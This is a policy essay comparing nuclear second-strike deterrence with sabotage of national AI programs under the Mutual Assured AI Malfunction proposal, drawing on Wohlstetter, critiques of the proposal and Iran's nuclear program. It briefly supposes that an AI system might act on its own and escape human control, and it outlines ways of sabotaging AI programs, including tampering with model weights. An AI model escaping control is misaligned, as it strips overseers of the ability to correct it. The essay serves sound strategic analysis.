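# Does a Sabotaged National AI Program Have Anything Like a Second Strike?

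## What a second strike is and what it did in nuclear deterrence

In nuclear strategy, a first strike is an attack meant to disable an opponent's key capability before the opponent can use it. A second strike is retaliation by forces that survived the first strike. American strategists worked out the distinction in the 1950s while studying how to keep the Soviet Union from launching a surprise attack. They concluded that a country deters such an attack by being able to absorb it and do terrible damage in return, an idea that still shapes nuclear forces.

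Some strategists now expect rival states to sabotage each other's artificial intelligence programs, where sabotage means any deliberate disabling of a program, from covert interference to open attack. Under the 2025 proposal called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), states deter bids for AI dominance by threatening such sabotage, and its proponents hold that the scheme needs no retaliation to work. This raises the question of what a state can do after its program has been disabled, and whether any of its options resemble a second strike. The answer depends on what the second strike did in nuclear deterrence beyond providing revenge.

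### Why owning the weapons was not enough

In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, Albert Wohlstetter (1958) argued against the belief, held by many Western writers of the 1950s, that two nuclear-armed powers would deter each other more or less automatically. Wohlstetter was an analyst at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. His article was "an instant sensation" when it appeared in a journal in January 1959, according to The Defense Post (2024).

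Wohlstetter's best criticism was of an example by the journalist Richard Rovere, in which the Russians had ten thousand warheads with a missile for each, and the Americans had ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers. Rovere thought a Russian attack would still be madness, since ten hydrogen bombs are enough to ruin a country. Wohlstetter pointed out that this assumes the ten bombs would reach their targets. Even if the bombers were kept at ten separate places, in shelters that could withstand any explosion unless they were inside its crater, he reckoned the chance of one of them surviving at about one in a million. He wrote that "to deter an attack means being able to strike back in spite of it," so deterrence depends on the force left after the attack.

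Survival was only one of the six hurdles he listed. A retaliatory force must run stably and affordably in peacetime. It must survive the attack. Someone must then decide to retaliate and get the order through. The weapons must reach enemy territory, get past the air defenses, and destroy their targets despite shelters and evacuation. Failure at any hurdle prevents retaliation, so modest weaknesses compound. A bomber that clears each of the five wartime hurdles four times out of five completes its mission only about one time in three.

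Wohlstetter also mocked planning against a clumsy Soviet attack, such as a mass of bombers coming over the Arctic with plenty of warning. He called such imagined attacks "Western-preferred Soviet strategies". Replying to a critic in Air & Space Forces Magazine, he defined second-strike capability as the ability to hit back "even after a well coordinated surprise attack", which means judging a force against the attack a competent enemy would choose.

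### The arithmetic of survival

A simplified case shows how far numbers help. Suppose an attacker destroys each launcher with probability 0.95, and the fate of each launcher is independent of the fate of the others. The chance that none survives is then 0.95 multiplied by itself once for every launcher:

- with 10 launchers, 0.95^10 ≈ 0.60, or about 60%
- with 100 launchers, 0.95^100 ≈ 0.006, or about 0.6%

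With equally good weapons, an attacker will probably avoid retaliation from a country with ten launchers but is nearly certain to face some from a country with a hundred. On average, five of the hundred launchers would survive the attack and could be used to strike back.

This depends on each launcher's survival being independent of the others'. If there is a 10% chance that the attacker has found a weakness common to the whole force, such as a single command post without which nothing can fire, the chance of no reply can never fall below 10%, however many launchers the defender has. Past a certain point, another launcher barely reduces that chance, and the money is better spent on removing the common weakness.

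Dispersal removes one such weakness, because a single bomb can no longer destroy several bombers on the same airfield. Wohlstetter noted that sites only have to be separated by the lethal diameter of the enemy's bombs, and that putting oceans between them adds little. But he thought dispersal alone was a losing strategy. A squadron of heavy bombers with its tankers might cost half a billion dollars over five years, and one missile costing perhaps sixteen million could destroy it. Even after allowing for missiles that fail or miss, he estimated that the defender would spend at least ten times as much as the attacker.

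Submarines move and hide, so an attacker has no fixed point to aim at. Wohlstetter thought the Polaris missile submarine, then still in development, had a particular advantage in surviving an attack. He was less sure that the order to retaliate would reach the submarine, since an enemy could jam long-distance communications or destroy the centers that transmit orders. The submarines therefore still shared a weakness, in their communications rather than their launchers. Missile submarines have nevertheless become the standard second-strike force.

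Shielding the country itself proved a worse investment. A study by the American general Glenn Kent concluded that an enemy could overwhelm any system for limiting damage by attacking with more weapons, at a lower cost than the defender's. According to Kent's memoir, *Thinking About America's Defense*, this finding moved American policy toward securing the second strike. Both superpowers had a secure second strike only from 1968, nearly twenty years after the first Soviet nuclear test, according to a university course page, *The Strategic Nuclear Balance during the Cold War*.

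### Punishment and denial

A second strike cannot save what the first strike destroyed. It deters because the attacker expects to suffer for attacking. The political scientist Glenn Snyder called this deterrence by punishment, a term still in use, and it works by threatening harm in return even if the act succeeds. He distinguished it from deterrence by denial, which discourages an act by making it likely to fail. Rushby (2025), in *An introduction to deterrence by denial*, dates the distinction to 1960, but Yamashita, in *Glenn Snyder's Deterrence Theory and NATO's Deterrence Strategy during the Cold War*, cites a Princeton monograph by Snyder from January 1959. Snyder was thinking of Europe, where denial meant troops who could stop the Soviet army from taking territory and punishment meant nuclear weapons.

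The two have opposite strengths. Yamashita explains them with a rough formula from the political scientist Alexander George, in which deterrence is likely to hold if the attacker believes that

p(C + R) > (1 − p)B

p is the probability that the defender retaliates, C is the attacker's cost, R is the further damage the attacker risks, and B is the benefit of attacking. If p is 0.5, the harm only has to exceed the benefit. If p is 0.1, the harm must be more than nine times the benefit. Nuclear punishment has a very large R, but p tends to be low because a government will hesitate to carry out a threat that could bring the same destruction on itself. With denial, R is smaller but p is high, since troops under attack will defend themselves.

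In the formula, the attacker loses the benefit whenever retaliation comes. This is right for denial, but an attacker who succeeds and is then punished often keeps what the attack won. A state that has set a rival's AI program back by a year keeps that advantage whatever happens to it afterward. In such cases the left side must exceed the whole of B, so if the probability of retaliation is one in ten, the harm must be more than ten times the benefit.

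Snyder conceded that no "absolutely sharp distinction" separates the two. An army that repels an invasion, for example, also inflicts losses. Later writers have mostly preferred denial. In Rushby's survey of the literature, Michael Mazarr judges it inherently more reliable, and Lawrence Freedman agrees because denial leaves the defender with some control over events if deterrence fails. Bryan Clark and Dan Patt doubt, among other objections, that denial works against "grey-zone" operations, which are hostile acts kept below the level of open war. Covert sabotage of a research program would belong in that category.

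### Three functions

Judging from this history, a second strike provides three things, and we can test any proposed equivalent against them. The list is an interpretation of Wohlstetter's argument and does not appear in this form in his article.

The first is survival: a means of reply outlasts the attack. The launcher arithmetic is about this function and no other.

The second is that the reply hurts the attacker more than the attack gained. Wohlstetter did not take this for granted even in nuclear war. The Soviet Union had lost more than 20 million people in the Second World War and had recovered well, so its leaders might accept heavy losses if waiting looked worse. "Deterrence is a matter of comparative risks," he wrote. An attacker weighs the reply against both the prize and what it fears will happen if it holds back. The same reasoning applies with some force to AI, because a government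 convinced that its rival is about to gain permanent dominance would accept a great deal of punishment to prevent it.

The third function, and the one people most often forget, is that a country with a second strike does not have to act first or in haste. If two powers could each destroy the other's forces by striking first, Wohlstetter argued, they would be like gunfighters in an old Western, where shooting first is the only reasonable hope of survival. War could then start even if neither side wanted it. When both sides have protected forces, they are under less pressure to strike first and can take precautions against accidents. Wohlstetter's example was the American "fail-safe" procedure. Bombers that took off on an uncertain warning turned back unless they received a specific order to continue, so a false alarm would only waste some fuel.

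Weapons that can strike but cannot survive an attack have the opposite effect. Wohlstetter worried about the Thor and Jupiter missiles that the United States was placing in Europe, within easy reach of Soviet attack. They would be of little use after a Soviet first strike but very useful in an American one, so Moscow could reasonably see them as preparation for one. He thought such a force would tend to provoke a war. Good defenses can also make it easier for a country to wait. Rushby reports the view of Paul Dibb and Richard Brabin-Smith, two Australian defense analysts, that a country confident it can stop an attack from succeeding has less need to respond early to warning.

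### The parts of an AI program

A missile force has one job, and an attacker can define fairly precisely what destroying it would mean. This is harder to define for a national AI program, which may belong to the state, private companies or both, and whose parts break in different ways.

| Part | What it is | What "disabled" can mean |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Specialized processors, many thousands of them at a large site | Physical loss, lasting until the state can buy or make more |
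| Sites | Data centers, with their cooling and networks | Surviving chips have nowhere to run |
| Power | Generation, grid connections and transformers | A pause until supply returns, or a long halt if equipment that is slow to replace has gone |
| Model weights | The numbers, learned in training, that make up an AI model and can be copied as files | Erasure, or hidden changes that make the model untrustworthy; theft costs the owner its lead and leaves the model working |
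| Code | The software for training and running models | Erasure, or errors that spoil results without anyone noticing |
| Know-how | What researchers have learned about which methods work, much of it unwritten | Gradual loss as people leave; almost impossible to destroy directly |
| Staff | Researchers, engineers and technicians | Death, detention, fear, or recruitment by someone else |

Most of these parts would be disabled only temporarily. A power cut during a training run may erase only the work done since the last checkpoint, a saved state from which staff can resume. Losing a large site's chips could set the program back much further, depending on who will sell replacements. How long the program is down therefore depends largely on reconstitution, which means restoring it from surviving data, chips, sites and people.

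The arithmetic for launchers also applies to copies of model weights, as does the warning about independence. Copies cost little compared with bombers, and an attacker who wants to erase a model must find every copy. But if someone tampers with the weights before the staff back them up, every backup contains the damage, and making more backups doesn't help. Chips can't be copied, and large training runs need great numbers of them working closely together, which gives a program a reason to put much of its computing power in a few places.

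### What sabotage leaves standing

The nuclear analogy fails here because a disarming first strike targets the means of retaliation (missiles, bombers and their command posts), while sabotage of an AI program targets a capacity for research and production. After the sabotage, the victim still has its submarines and cyber units, and it can still block exports. It therefore has everything it needs for cross-domain retaliation, which means answering an attack with a different kind of instrument. It may also be able to sabotage the attacker's program in return.

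The victim would, however, lose part of its ability to retaliate if its armed forces or cyber units run on the same models and data centers that the attacker has disabled. That ability would also be less secure if advanced AI could itself erode nuclear forces. Usually, though, the victim's means of retaliation meet Wohlstetter's requirement of surviving the attack, even if the victim has done nothing to prepare. The remaining difficulties are deciding to retaliate and making the reply effective.

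The decision is hard for two reasons. The first is attribution, or establishing who carried out an attack. A large missile attack leaves little doubt about its origin, but a substation fire or a failed training run may be sabotage or bad luck. The second is proportion. Wohlstetter observed that threats of massive nuclear retaliation for minor provocations had stopped being believable once the Soviet Union could hit back. A threat to answer a ruined data center with nuclear weapons would be just as hard to believe. In the formula, such a threat has an enormous R but a p close to zero.

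Secure nuclear forces may even make sabotage more tempting. Yamashita quotes the political scientist Robert Jervis on the stability-instability paradox, in which each side is relatively free to provoke the other at lower levels of violence because all-out nuclear war is so unlikely. During the Cold War, the worry was a conventional attack in Europe. Disabling a rival's computing site, perhaps without killing anyone, would be even less violent.

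A government might really use the remaining, smaller replies, but they may not hurt enough to deter an attack. The most natural one seems to be sabotaging the attacker's AI program in return, which can hurt the attacker only as much as that program is worth to it. The state with the strongest motive to disable the leader's program may be one that has fallen well behind and so has much less to lose.

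## Mutual Assured AI Malfunction and the claim that it needs no retaliation

Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, proposed MAIM in March 2025 with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI. Deterrence between great powers is the main idea of their paper, *Superintelligence Strategy*, which also covers keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and staying economically competitive. The paper argues against an American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence, which is AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A congressional commission had suggested such a project as a way to gain a strategic monopoly. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang thought China would respond while the United States was building it.

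### Why a rival would not wait

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* summarizes the reasoning as a dilemma. A state that builds superintelligence can threaten its rivals if it keeps control of the technology, and it puts every state in danger if it loses control. Its rivals therefore have a reason to stop the project in either case. A promise to use the technology peacefully would do little to reassure them, since nobody could enforce it afterward.

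Hendrycks and his coauthors most want to deter an intelligence recursion, fully autonomous AI research in which AI systems build their successors. In a podcast interview, Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja's *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (2025), Hendrycks gave the example of a company with about 200 researchers that might suddenly have 100,000, all working at a hundred times human speed. A rival only a few months behind at the start might never catch up.

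In some of his examples, the leader could then use AI to weaken a rival's second strike. AI might help to find missile submarines by making the oceans more transparent, or help to design missile defenses that work. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) also argues that a large lead in AI could let one nuclear power disarm another. Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, is more doubtful. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, he points out that governments can cut nuclear command systems off from outside networks. He thinks that even an exotic attack on the launchers would probably miss some, perhaps leaving dozens of warheads for retaliation. MAIM depends on a rival government being worried enough to act, not on who is right about this.

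### From espionage to open hostilities

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang arrange the possible actions on a ladder. Espionage against AI developers is at the bottom. The theft of model weights and covert sabotage that degrades a training run come next, followed by open cyberattacks on data centers or the power plants that supply them. Physical attacks on the same targets are one rung higher. Broader hostilities, including threats against assets unrelated to AI, are at the top.

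They think physical attacks are probably unnecessary, and Hendrycks called them "pretty needless" in the interview with Frazier and colleagues. Theft is an odd step on the ladder, because it leaves the victim with a working model. An unnamed commenter on a critical article defended its inclusion, arguing that a rival fears the gap in capabilities and that stealing the weights narrows it.

The ladder is also meant to show each state what the other is prepared to do, so that neither is as likely to mistake a cyberattack on a data center for the start of a war. For similar reasons, the proposal favors building large data centers far from cities and allowing inspections, so that rivals can tell a bid for dominance from an ordinary AI service. Ideally, no state would have to sabotage another's program, and according to the Center for AI Safety, the threat alone could be enough. Hendrycks and his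 coauthors see the resulting standoff as temporary, a way to gain time for better verification and more cooperation.

*Superintelligence Strategy* both predicts this standoff and recommends it, though it doesn't always clearly separate the two. It argues that states will threaten each other's AI projects anyway, and that governments should make those threats more orderly.

### How the roles are reversed

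A diagram in "Superintelligence Strategy" compares MAIM with mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff in which each side can destroy the other even after being attacked. The diagram matches a nuclear first strike with a bid for AI dominance and labels both "unstable". If we follow this comparison through, the roles of the other parts of nuclear deterrence change too.

| | MAD | MAIM |
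|---|---|---|
| Act to deter | A nuclear first strike | A bid for superintelligence |
| Threat | Nuclear retaliation | Sabotage of the AI program |
| When the threatening state acts | After the attack | Before the program succeeds |
| What must survive | The forces for retaliation | The means of sabotage |
| What must remain vulnerable | Cities and industry | AI programs |

Sabotage, which the victim would regard as a first strike, therefore plays the role that retaliation plays in MAD. This description is fair only if trying to build superintelligence counts as an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, say that it can. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND had called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these words better describe the pursuit of total dominance, and that sabotaging it would be self-defense.

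Most governments don't see AI development this way yet. Wildeford and Delaney note in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that training AI is a normal and legitimate activity today, whereas firing missiles at a data center is far outside accepted behavior. Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to change, as they did toward MAD, which would have sounded absurd in 1930. Until then, a state that sabotages a rival's program will believe it is responding to aggression, and so will the rival when it retaliates.

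The difference in timing follows from what superintelligence would do to the loser. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes the point with a formal model. In a nuclear standoff, a first strike becomes attractive once the prize is larger than

V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

Here π is the probability that the strike destroys the enemy's arsenal before it can retaliate, D is the damage from a nuclear war, and I is a cost that the attacker pays in any case. To see how this works, set I to zero and D to 100:

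- if the first strike succeeds nine times in ten, the prize only has to be worth more than about 11
- if it succeeds half the time, the prize has to be worth more than 100
- if it succeeds one time in ten, the prize has to be worth more than 900

A secure second strike makes π very small, so almost no prize is worth the risk. The model has no equivalent of a second strike in a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work. It assumes that the winner will dominate the loser in every domain, so the loser cannot credibly threaten to retaliate. Delaney's doubts about disarming a nuclear power also apply to this assumption. But a government that accepts it has to act before its rival succeeds, because retaliating afterward would be useless.

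MAIM therefore lacks much of the third function of a second strike, which is to let a country be patient. A country with missile submarines at sea can take a week to find out what happened and decide what to do, but one that relies on sabotage has to act before its rival's program reaches a certain point, and it may not know when that will be.

### Why the proposal opposes fortified data centers

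Protecting missiles and submarines makes nuclear deterrence more stable. Deterrence becomes less stable when a country protects its cities, because this weakens the other side's retaliation and can make an attack look worthwhile. Partly for this reason, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defenses in the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty.

In MAIM, the AI program has the role that cities have in nuclear deterrence. The other side threatens it, and the threat only works if the program remains vulnerable. A data center that could withstand sabotage would therefore have the effect of a missile defense system, even though it resembles a submarine in being a valuable asset that an enemy would like to destroy. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also compare it to missile defense, citing the ABM Treaty. They recommend formal understandings that states will not fortify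 their data centers, because even rumors of such construction could make a rival fear a bid for dominance.

They also doubt that fortification is practical. They estimate that an underground data center would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, and that the whole project could cost several hundred billion dollars. Expanding it later would be very difficult, and rivals could sabotage it during construction.

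The same reasoning applies to more modest precautions, although "Superintelligence Strategy" doesn't draw this conclusion. If a state keeps spare chips and clean copies of its model weights, it can restart a disabled program sooner, so the threat of sabotage deters it less. These precautions are prudent for a government worried about being attacked, but its rival may see them as preparation for a race that nobody can stop. Wohlstetter had a similar worry about missiles that could be read as preparation for a first strike, but here the ability to survive an attack causes the alarm.

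Delaney's advice depends entirely on whether one wants MAIM to work. For those who do, he suggests building data centers in remote places and stopping short of the highest level of cybersecurity. Rivals could then see more of what was happening and would be less likely to resort to missiles. For those who would rather the United States race ahead, he suggests hardening data centers, spreading training over many sites, and committing to severe retaliation against sabotage.

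A partly protected program could be worse for stability than an unprotected one. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) concludes that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other forms of sabotage, MAIM would rest on the threat of missile attack alone, which would be "dangerously unstable". Security measures would remove the lower rungs of the ladder and leave the most violent ones. Resilience would instead calm the race, according to Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026) and Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*.

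### Seven conditions for nuclear deterrence

Wildeford and Delaney published the most systematic comparison with MAD in April 2025, about a month after the proposal. They list seven conditions that they think make MAD work, and judge that four fail for MAIM and three are uncertain. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites their article as one of several critiques, along with work from RAND and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

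| What makes MAD work | Does it hold for MAIM? | Their reason |
|---|---|---|
| There is a clear red line | No | AI improves gradually, and no single step is as unmistakable as a nuclear launch |
| States can see an attack coming | No | A state could hide its AI development, and a rival could misjudge even a visible program |
| States know who attacked | No | Advanced AI could imitate another country's methods |
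| The ability to retaliate survives a first strike | Uncertain | Nobody knows what attacks using advanced AI could do to a country's defenses |
| Retaliation is very likely to succeed | Uncertain | The target state could rebuild its data centers or move training elsewhere |
| States are unlikely to lose control of the weapons | Uncertain | An AI system might act on its own and escape human control |
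| Both sides understand the situation | No | Governments have not yet adopted this way of thinking |

The fourth and fifth conditions bear most directly on the second strike, but they are easy to misread because they concern an attack by a state that already has very advanced AI. Wildeford and Delaney ask whether the victim of such an attack could still retaliate. It might have lost that ability, and nobody can say how likely that is. A state whose own AI program has just been sabotaged is in a different situation. It usually keeps its means of retaliation, so its position on this point is much better than "uncertain" suggests.

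In the fifth condition, retaliation means sabotage. Wildeford and Delaney doubt that sabotage would stop a rival for long, because a determined state could rebuild, or spread its training over many places so that no single attack would disable it. This resilience would make MAIM's threat less reliable, but it would also improve a sabotaged program's chances of recovery. Even then, recovery serves only the first function of a second strike. It takes away some of what the saboteur gained but does the saboteur no further harm.

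The commenter from the proposal's side said that the article pointed to real ways in which MAD is more stable, but overstated the difficulties for MAIM. The commenter suggested the intelligence recursion as a usable red line, arguing that thousands of AI systems doing fully automated research would probably need months to reach superintelligence, and that rivals could detect and disrupt them in that time. This seems reasonable if the estimate is right and rivals can see what is going on. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliable observation is harder than the proposal assumes. It is probably also harder in some countries than in others. Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues that American AI development was "basically an open book" to China, but he also urged the United States to improve its spying on foreign programs.

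### The reply that MAIM is preemption

In September 2025, Hendrycks and Khoja replied that critics were judging MAIM by the wrong standard. They say MAD is built around retaliation, while MAIM is built around preemption, which they compare to American action against Iran's nuclear program. A state sabotages a superintelligence project because it regards the project as an imminent threat, not because it has been attacked. MAIM therefore "doesn't depend on retaliation". Nor does it depend on attribution, since the risk of sabotage can discourage a project even if its owner will never learn who was responsible.

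This is deterrence by denial, and a simple calculation shows why the identity of the saboteur drops out. Suppose that a state considering a bid for superintelligence cares only about the likely gain and the money it still has to spend. It will go ahead if

(1 − s)B > C

where s is the probability that sabotage stops the project for good, B is the value of success, and C is the remaining cost. Nothing in the formula depends on who carries out the sabotage. Several rivals can even add to each other's threats. If three of them each have an independent 50% chance of stopping the project, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.5³, or about 88%.

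But by the same calculation, denial becomes much more demanding when success is very valuable. If success is worth ten times the remaining cost, sabotage has to work more than 90% of the time to make the attempt not worthwhile. If it is worth a hundred times the cost, sabotage has to work more than 99% of the time. A government that expects superintelligence to bring lasting dominance might put the ratio higher still. The uncertainty in Wildeford and Delaney's fifth condition therefore matters a great deal, because sabotage that works four times out of five would leave such a government with a good reason to try.

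Rehman and his colleagues, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, raised a closely related objection. A state loses its AI program whether it gives the program up or a rival sabotages it. If the two losses are about equal, the state gains little by stopping voluntarily and may as well continue and risk sabotage. The threat of nuclear retaliation avoids this problem because a country that refrains from attacking keeps its cities.

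Hendrycks and Khoja respond that threats tied to especially dangerous methods can push even a state determined to race toward safer ones. They add that protecting its program against sabotage would divert money from research. If the state still hardened its data centers and refused to negotiate, its intentions would be plain, and other states could "justifiably consider sober next steps", which they don't specify. They also doubt that any state expecting this response would race regardless of the consequences.

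The ladder goes beyond denial at its top rung, which includes threats against assets unrelated to AI. These threats would add a penalty to the loss of the program. That would help with Rehman's objection, but it is deterrence by punishment, and it works only if the racing state knows who would punish it.

Attribution also matters for communication. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to use early, limited sabotage to warn a rival that it has crossed a line. If the rival's engineers mistake a spoiled training run for a software fault, the sabotage delays the project without warning anyone. If they recognize it as sabotage but can't tell who did it, their government doesn't know whose demands to consider. This makes it hard for a state to bargain through anonymous sabotage, even when the sabotage denies its rival success.

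### Deterring the racer and deterring the saboteur

Hendrycks and Khoja's reply concerns the racer, the state trying to build superintelligence. It applies much less to the saboteur, which must decide whether disabling the program is worth the consequences. Retaliation matters a great deal to that decision, and so does attribution, because a state that expects to remain anonymous has less reason to fear a response.

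Wildeford and Delaney consider the risk of retaliation the biggest problem with MAIM's threats. The United States said in 2018 that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and a missile strike on an American data center would be even more provocative. China's leaders might decide to risk American domination rather than nuclear war. In that case the United States could ignore the threat of sabotage, however vulnerable its data centers were.

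Delaney later separated the steps and estimated a probability for each. He gave about a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone developed superintelligence. If China believed this, he gave a 60% chance that it would sabotage American AI seriously enough to delay it by at least six months, and if it did, a 60% chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying the three gives about 25%, so by this one researcher's estimates, the argument as a whole is unlikely even though each step is fairly plausible. Delaney also notes that the last two steps affect each other, because China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to escalate.

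A convincing threat of retaliation would therefore both protect an AI program and weaken MAIM. A large power may want rivals to believe that it would sabotage their dangerous projects, and also to fear sabotaging its own. If both sides' retaliatory threats are believable, neither can rely on sabotage to stop the other from racing. Without believable threats of retaliation on either side, MAIM's threats of sabotage become more credible, but ordinary AI programs lose some of their protection.

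MAIM is supposed to spare those ordinary programs. Inspections could help a cautious government distinguish them from bids for dominance, but wouldn't stop a government that simply wanted to damage a competitor. When Hendrycks explained MAIM to Frazier and colleagues, he compared it to the way great powers refrain from attacking each other's electricity grids. China could take down an American grid, he said, but the United States "would probably do the same back to them". That restraint depends on the threat of retaliation, even if the threat against a superintelligence project does not.

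## Iran's nuclear program after sabotage and bombing

Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear program, the best-documented case of a strategic technology program under repeated sabotage. Over more than fifteen years, attackers have used a computer worm, explosives, assassination and finally open bombing against it. Until June 2025, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, counted Iran's centrifuges and weighed its uranium, so outsiders could see fairly well what the earlier attacks had destroyed and how quickly Iran recovered. Iran also retaliated several times outside the nuclear field.

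Most of the attacks targeted uranium enrichment. Less than 1% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the kind that can sustain a chain reaction. Centrifuges, fast-spinning machines linked in groups called cascades, raise that share step by step. Power reactors typically use uranium enriched to between 3% and 5%, and weapons use about 90%. Iran, which says its program is peaceful, built its main enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow and kept much of its most enriched uranium in tunnels at Isfahan.

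### Stuxnet and the thousand centrifuges

In 2010, security researchers discovered Stuxnet, a computer worm that made centrifuges break. Press investigations have attributed it to the United States and Israel, though neither government has acknowledged it. The Christian Science Monitor reported that Iran's Natanz enrichment plant had 8,692 installed centrifuges in November 2009, and that Iran had disconnected about 1,000 of them by the following February. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, inferred that these machines had broken. Iran's IR-1 centrifuges, an early design, often broke anyway, but these losses were unusually high, and Albright and his colleagues thought Stuxnet was a possible cause.

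That is between 11% and 12% of the installed machines. *Refining MAIM*, a 2025 critique from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives 11% and argues that a similar attack on AI chips would probably only slow a program down. The percentage is sound as a count of broken machines, but it understates the disruption because Stuxnet also shut down many cascades for months, according to a February 2011 update by the same three analysts, quoted in Iran Times.

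Iran replaced the broken centrifuges quickly, even though sanctions banned it from buying nuclear equipment abroad. Daily Alert's *Iran's Natanz Nuclear Facility Recovered Quickly from Stuxnet Cyberattack* (2011), a digest of a press report, describes hundreds of new centrifuges arriving at the plant. The Institute for Science and International Security (2011) later compared how much enriched uranium Natanz produced per kilogram of material fed into its centrifuges. The ratio rose after the attack, and by October 2011 it was about the same as in the summer of 2009, just before the worm probably arrived, so by this measure the plant had no lasting damage.

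It is less clear whether Stuxnet delayed enrichment itself. The February 2011 update concluded that Stuxnet slowed the plant's expansion but "did not stop it or even delay the continued buildup" of low-enriched uranium. A passage quoted in flyingpenguin's *Stuxnet Failed to Stop or Delay LEU* says Iran had taken steps to maintain and even increase production. Three months before the update, however, *IAEA Iran Safeguards Report* (Albright, Stricker and Walrond, 2010) had described a mysterious halt to enrichment at Natanz and suggested that production might have fallen.

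These findings are compatible, since a stockpile can keep growing through a short stoppage. But nobody knows how many more centrifuges Iran would have installed without the worm. The update still called the effect "significant", according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, partly because Iran might have had materials for only 12,000 to 15,000 IR-1 centrifuges in all. With 9,000 deployed and 1,000 broken, it could have built 2,000 to 5,000 more, so a few more attacks of the same size might have used up its reserve. But Iran had about 19,000 centrifuges when it negotiated limits on its program in 2015, so either the estimate was too low or Iran had found more material.

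### Natanz in 2020 and 2021

The 2015 agreement limited enrichment in exchange for relief from sanctions. The United States left it in 2018, and Iran began exceeding the limits a year later. Then the sabotage resumed. An explosion in July 2020 wrecked a centrifuge assembly workshop at Natanz. In November, assassins killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, the physicist who Western governments believed had led Iran's past work on weapons. Another explosion, in April 2021, cut the power to the underground enrichment plant at Natanz. Iran blamed Israel for the killing and the power cut.

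Iran's most important response was to enrich uranium to higher levels and limit inspections. Within days of Fakhrizadeh's death, its parliament passed a law requiring enrichment to 20% and threatening to restrict inspections. In February 2021, the IAEA lost access to the workshops where Iran makes and assembles centrifuges. Two days after the April explosion, Iran announced that it would enrich to 60%, its highest level yet, and President Hassan Rouhani presented this as an answer to the sabotage.

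Iran had other reasons to expand its program, especially its dispute with the United States over sanctions, and it might eventually have enriched uranium to 60% without the explosion. Even so, its response weakens the case that limited sabotage can work as a warning, because Iran treated the sabotage as a reason to move closer to a weapon and let inspectors see less.

### What the bombing of June 2025 left behind

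Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear facilities on 13 June 2025, and the United States attacked three of them on 22 June. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) has the last estimate of the stock before the bombing. Iran had 9,874.9 kg of enriched uranium, of which 9,040.5 kg was in the form that centrifuges use:

| Enriched up to | Stock on 13 June 2025 |
|---|---|
| 2% | 2,391.1 kg |
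| 5% | 6,024.4 kg |
| 20% | 184.1 kg |
| 60% | 440.9 kg |

The 60% material matters most because it has already undergone nearly all the enrichment work needed to make weapons-grade uranium. Natural uranium contains about 138 other atoms for every atom of uranium-235. At 5% enrichment there are 19, and at 60% there is less than one. According to Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections*, the 440.9 kg would be enough for ten weapons by an IAEA yardstick if Iran enriched it further.

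The attacks affected seven facilities that had held nuclear material, including the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow, as well as an unfinished reactor at Khondab. Iran's foreign minister said in November 2025 that the country was not enriching uranium because of the damage. But in February 2026, the IAEA and Western governments still believed that most of the uranium enriched to 60%, the program's most valuable product, was intact. So the bombing had apparently stopped enrichment but left Iran with most of this stock.

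The bombing also left the attackers knowing much less about the program. Before June 2025, IAEA inspectors had visited Iranian facilities almost daily, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. In July, Iran suspended cooperation with the agency by law. *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* (Davenport, 2025) reports that Iran agreed in September on a way to resume inspections, but canceled the agreement in November after the IAEA's board demanded information about the uranium. Inspectors returned to most of the undamaged sites, but Iran kept them out of the bombed ones and a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Iran had declared that plant the day before the war, and no inspector has ever seen it.

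By early 2026, the IAEA was relying on commercial satellite images for those sites. Its *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026), dated 27 February, describes regular vehicle traffic around the tunnels at Isfahan. The agency also saw activity at Natanz and Fordow but couldn't tell what it was.

### The war of 2026 and the missing uranium

The United States and Israel attacked again the next day. Donald Trump had said the 2025 strikes "obliterated" the program, but he insisted the new war was meant to keep Iran from building a nuclear weapon. The new attacks damaged entrance buildings at Natanz and badly damaged a heavy water plant at Khondab. They also hit a plant at Ardakan that processes uranium ore and, for the second time, a centrifuge workshop at Karaj, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and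 Monitoring and NPT Safeguards Reports* (2026).

No comparable figure for the uranium exists after the war. Al-Monitor (2026) reported that the IAEA's June 2026 reports differed very little from those issued just before the fighting. The agency was still using its estimate for 13 June 2025 because it could not make a new one. In November 2026 it could not verify the location or condition of the 440.9 kg of highly enriched uranium, or find the other 8,599.6 kg listed in the table above.

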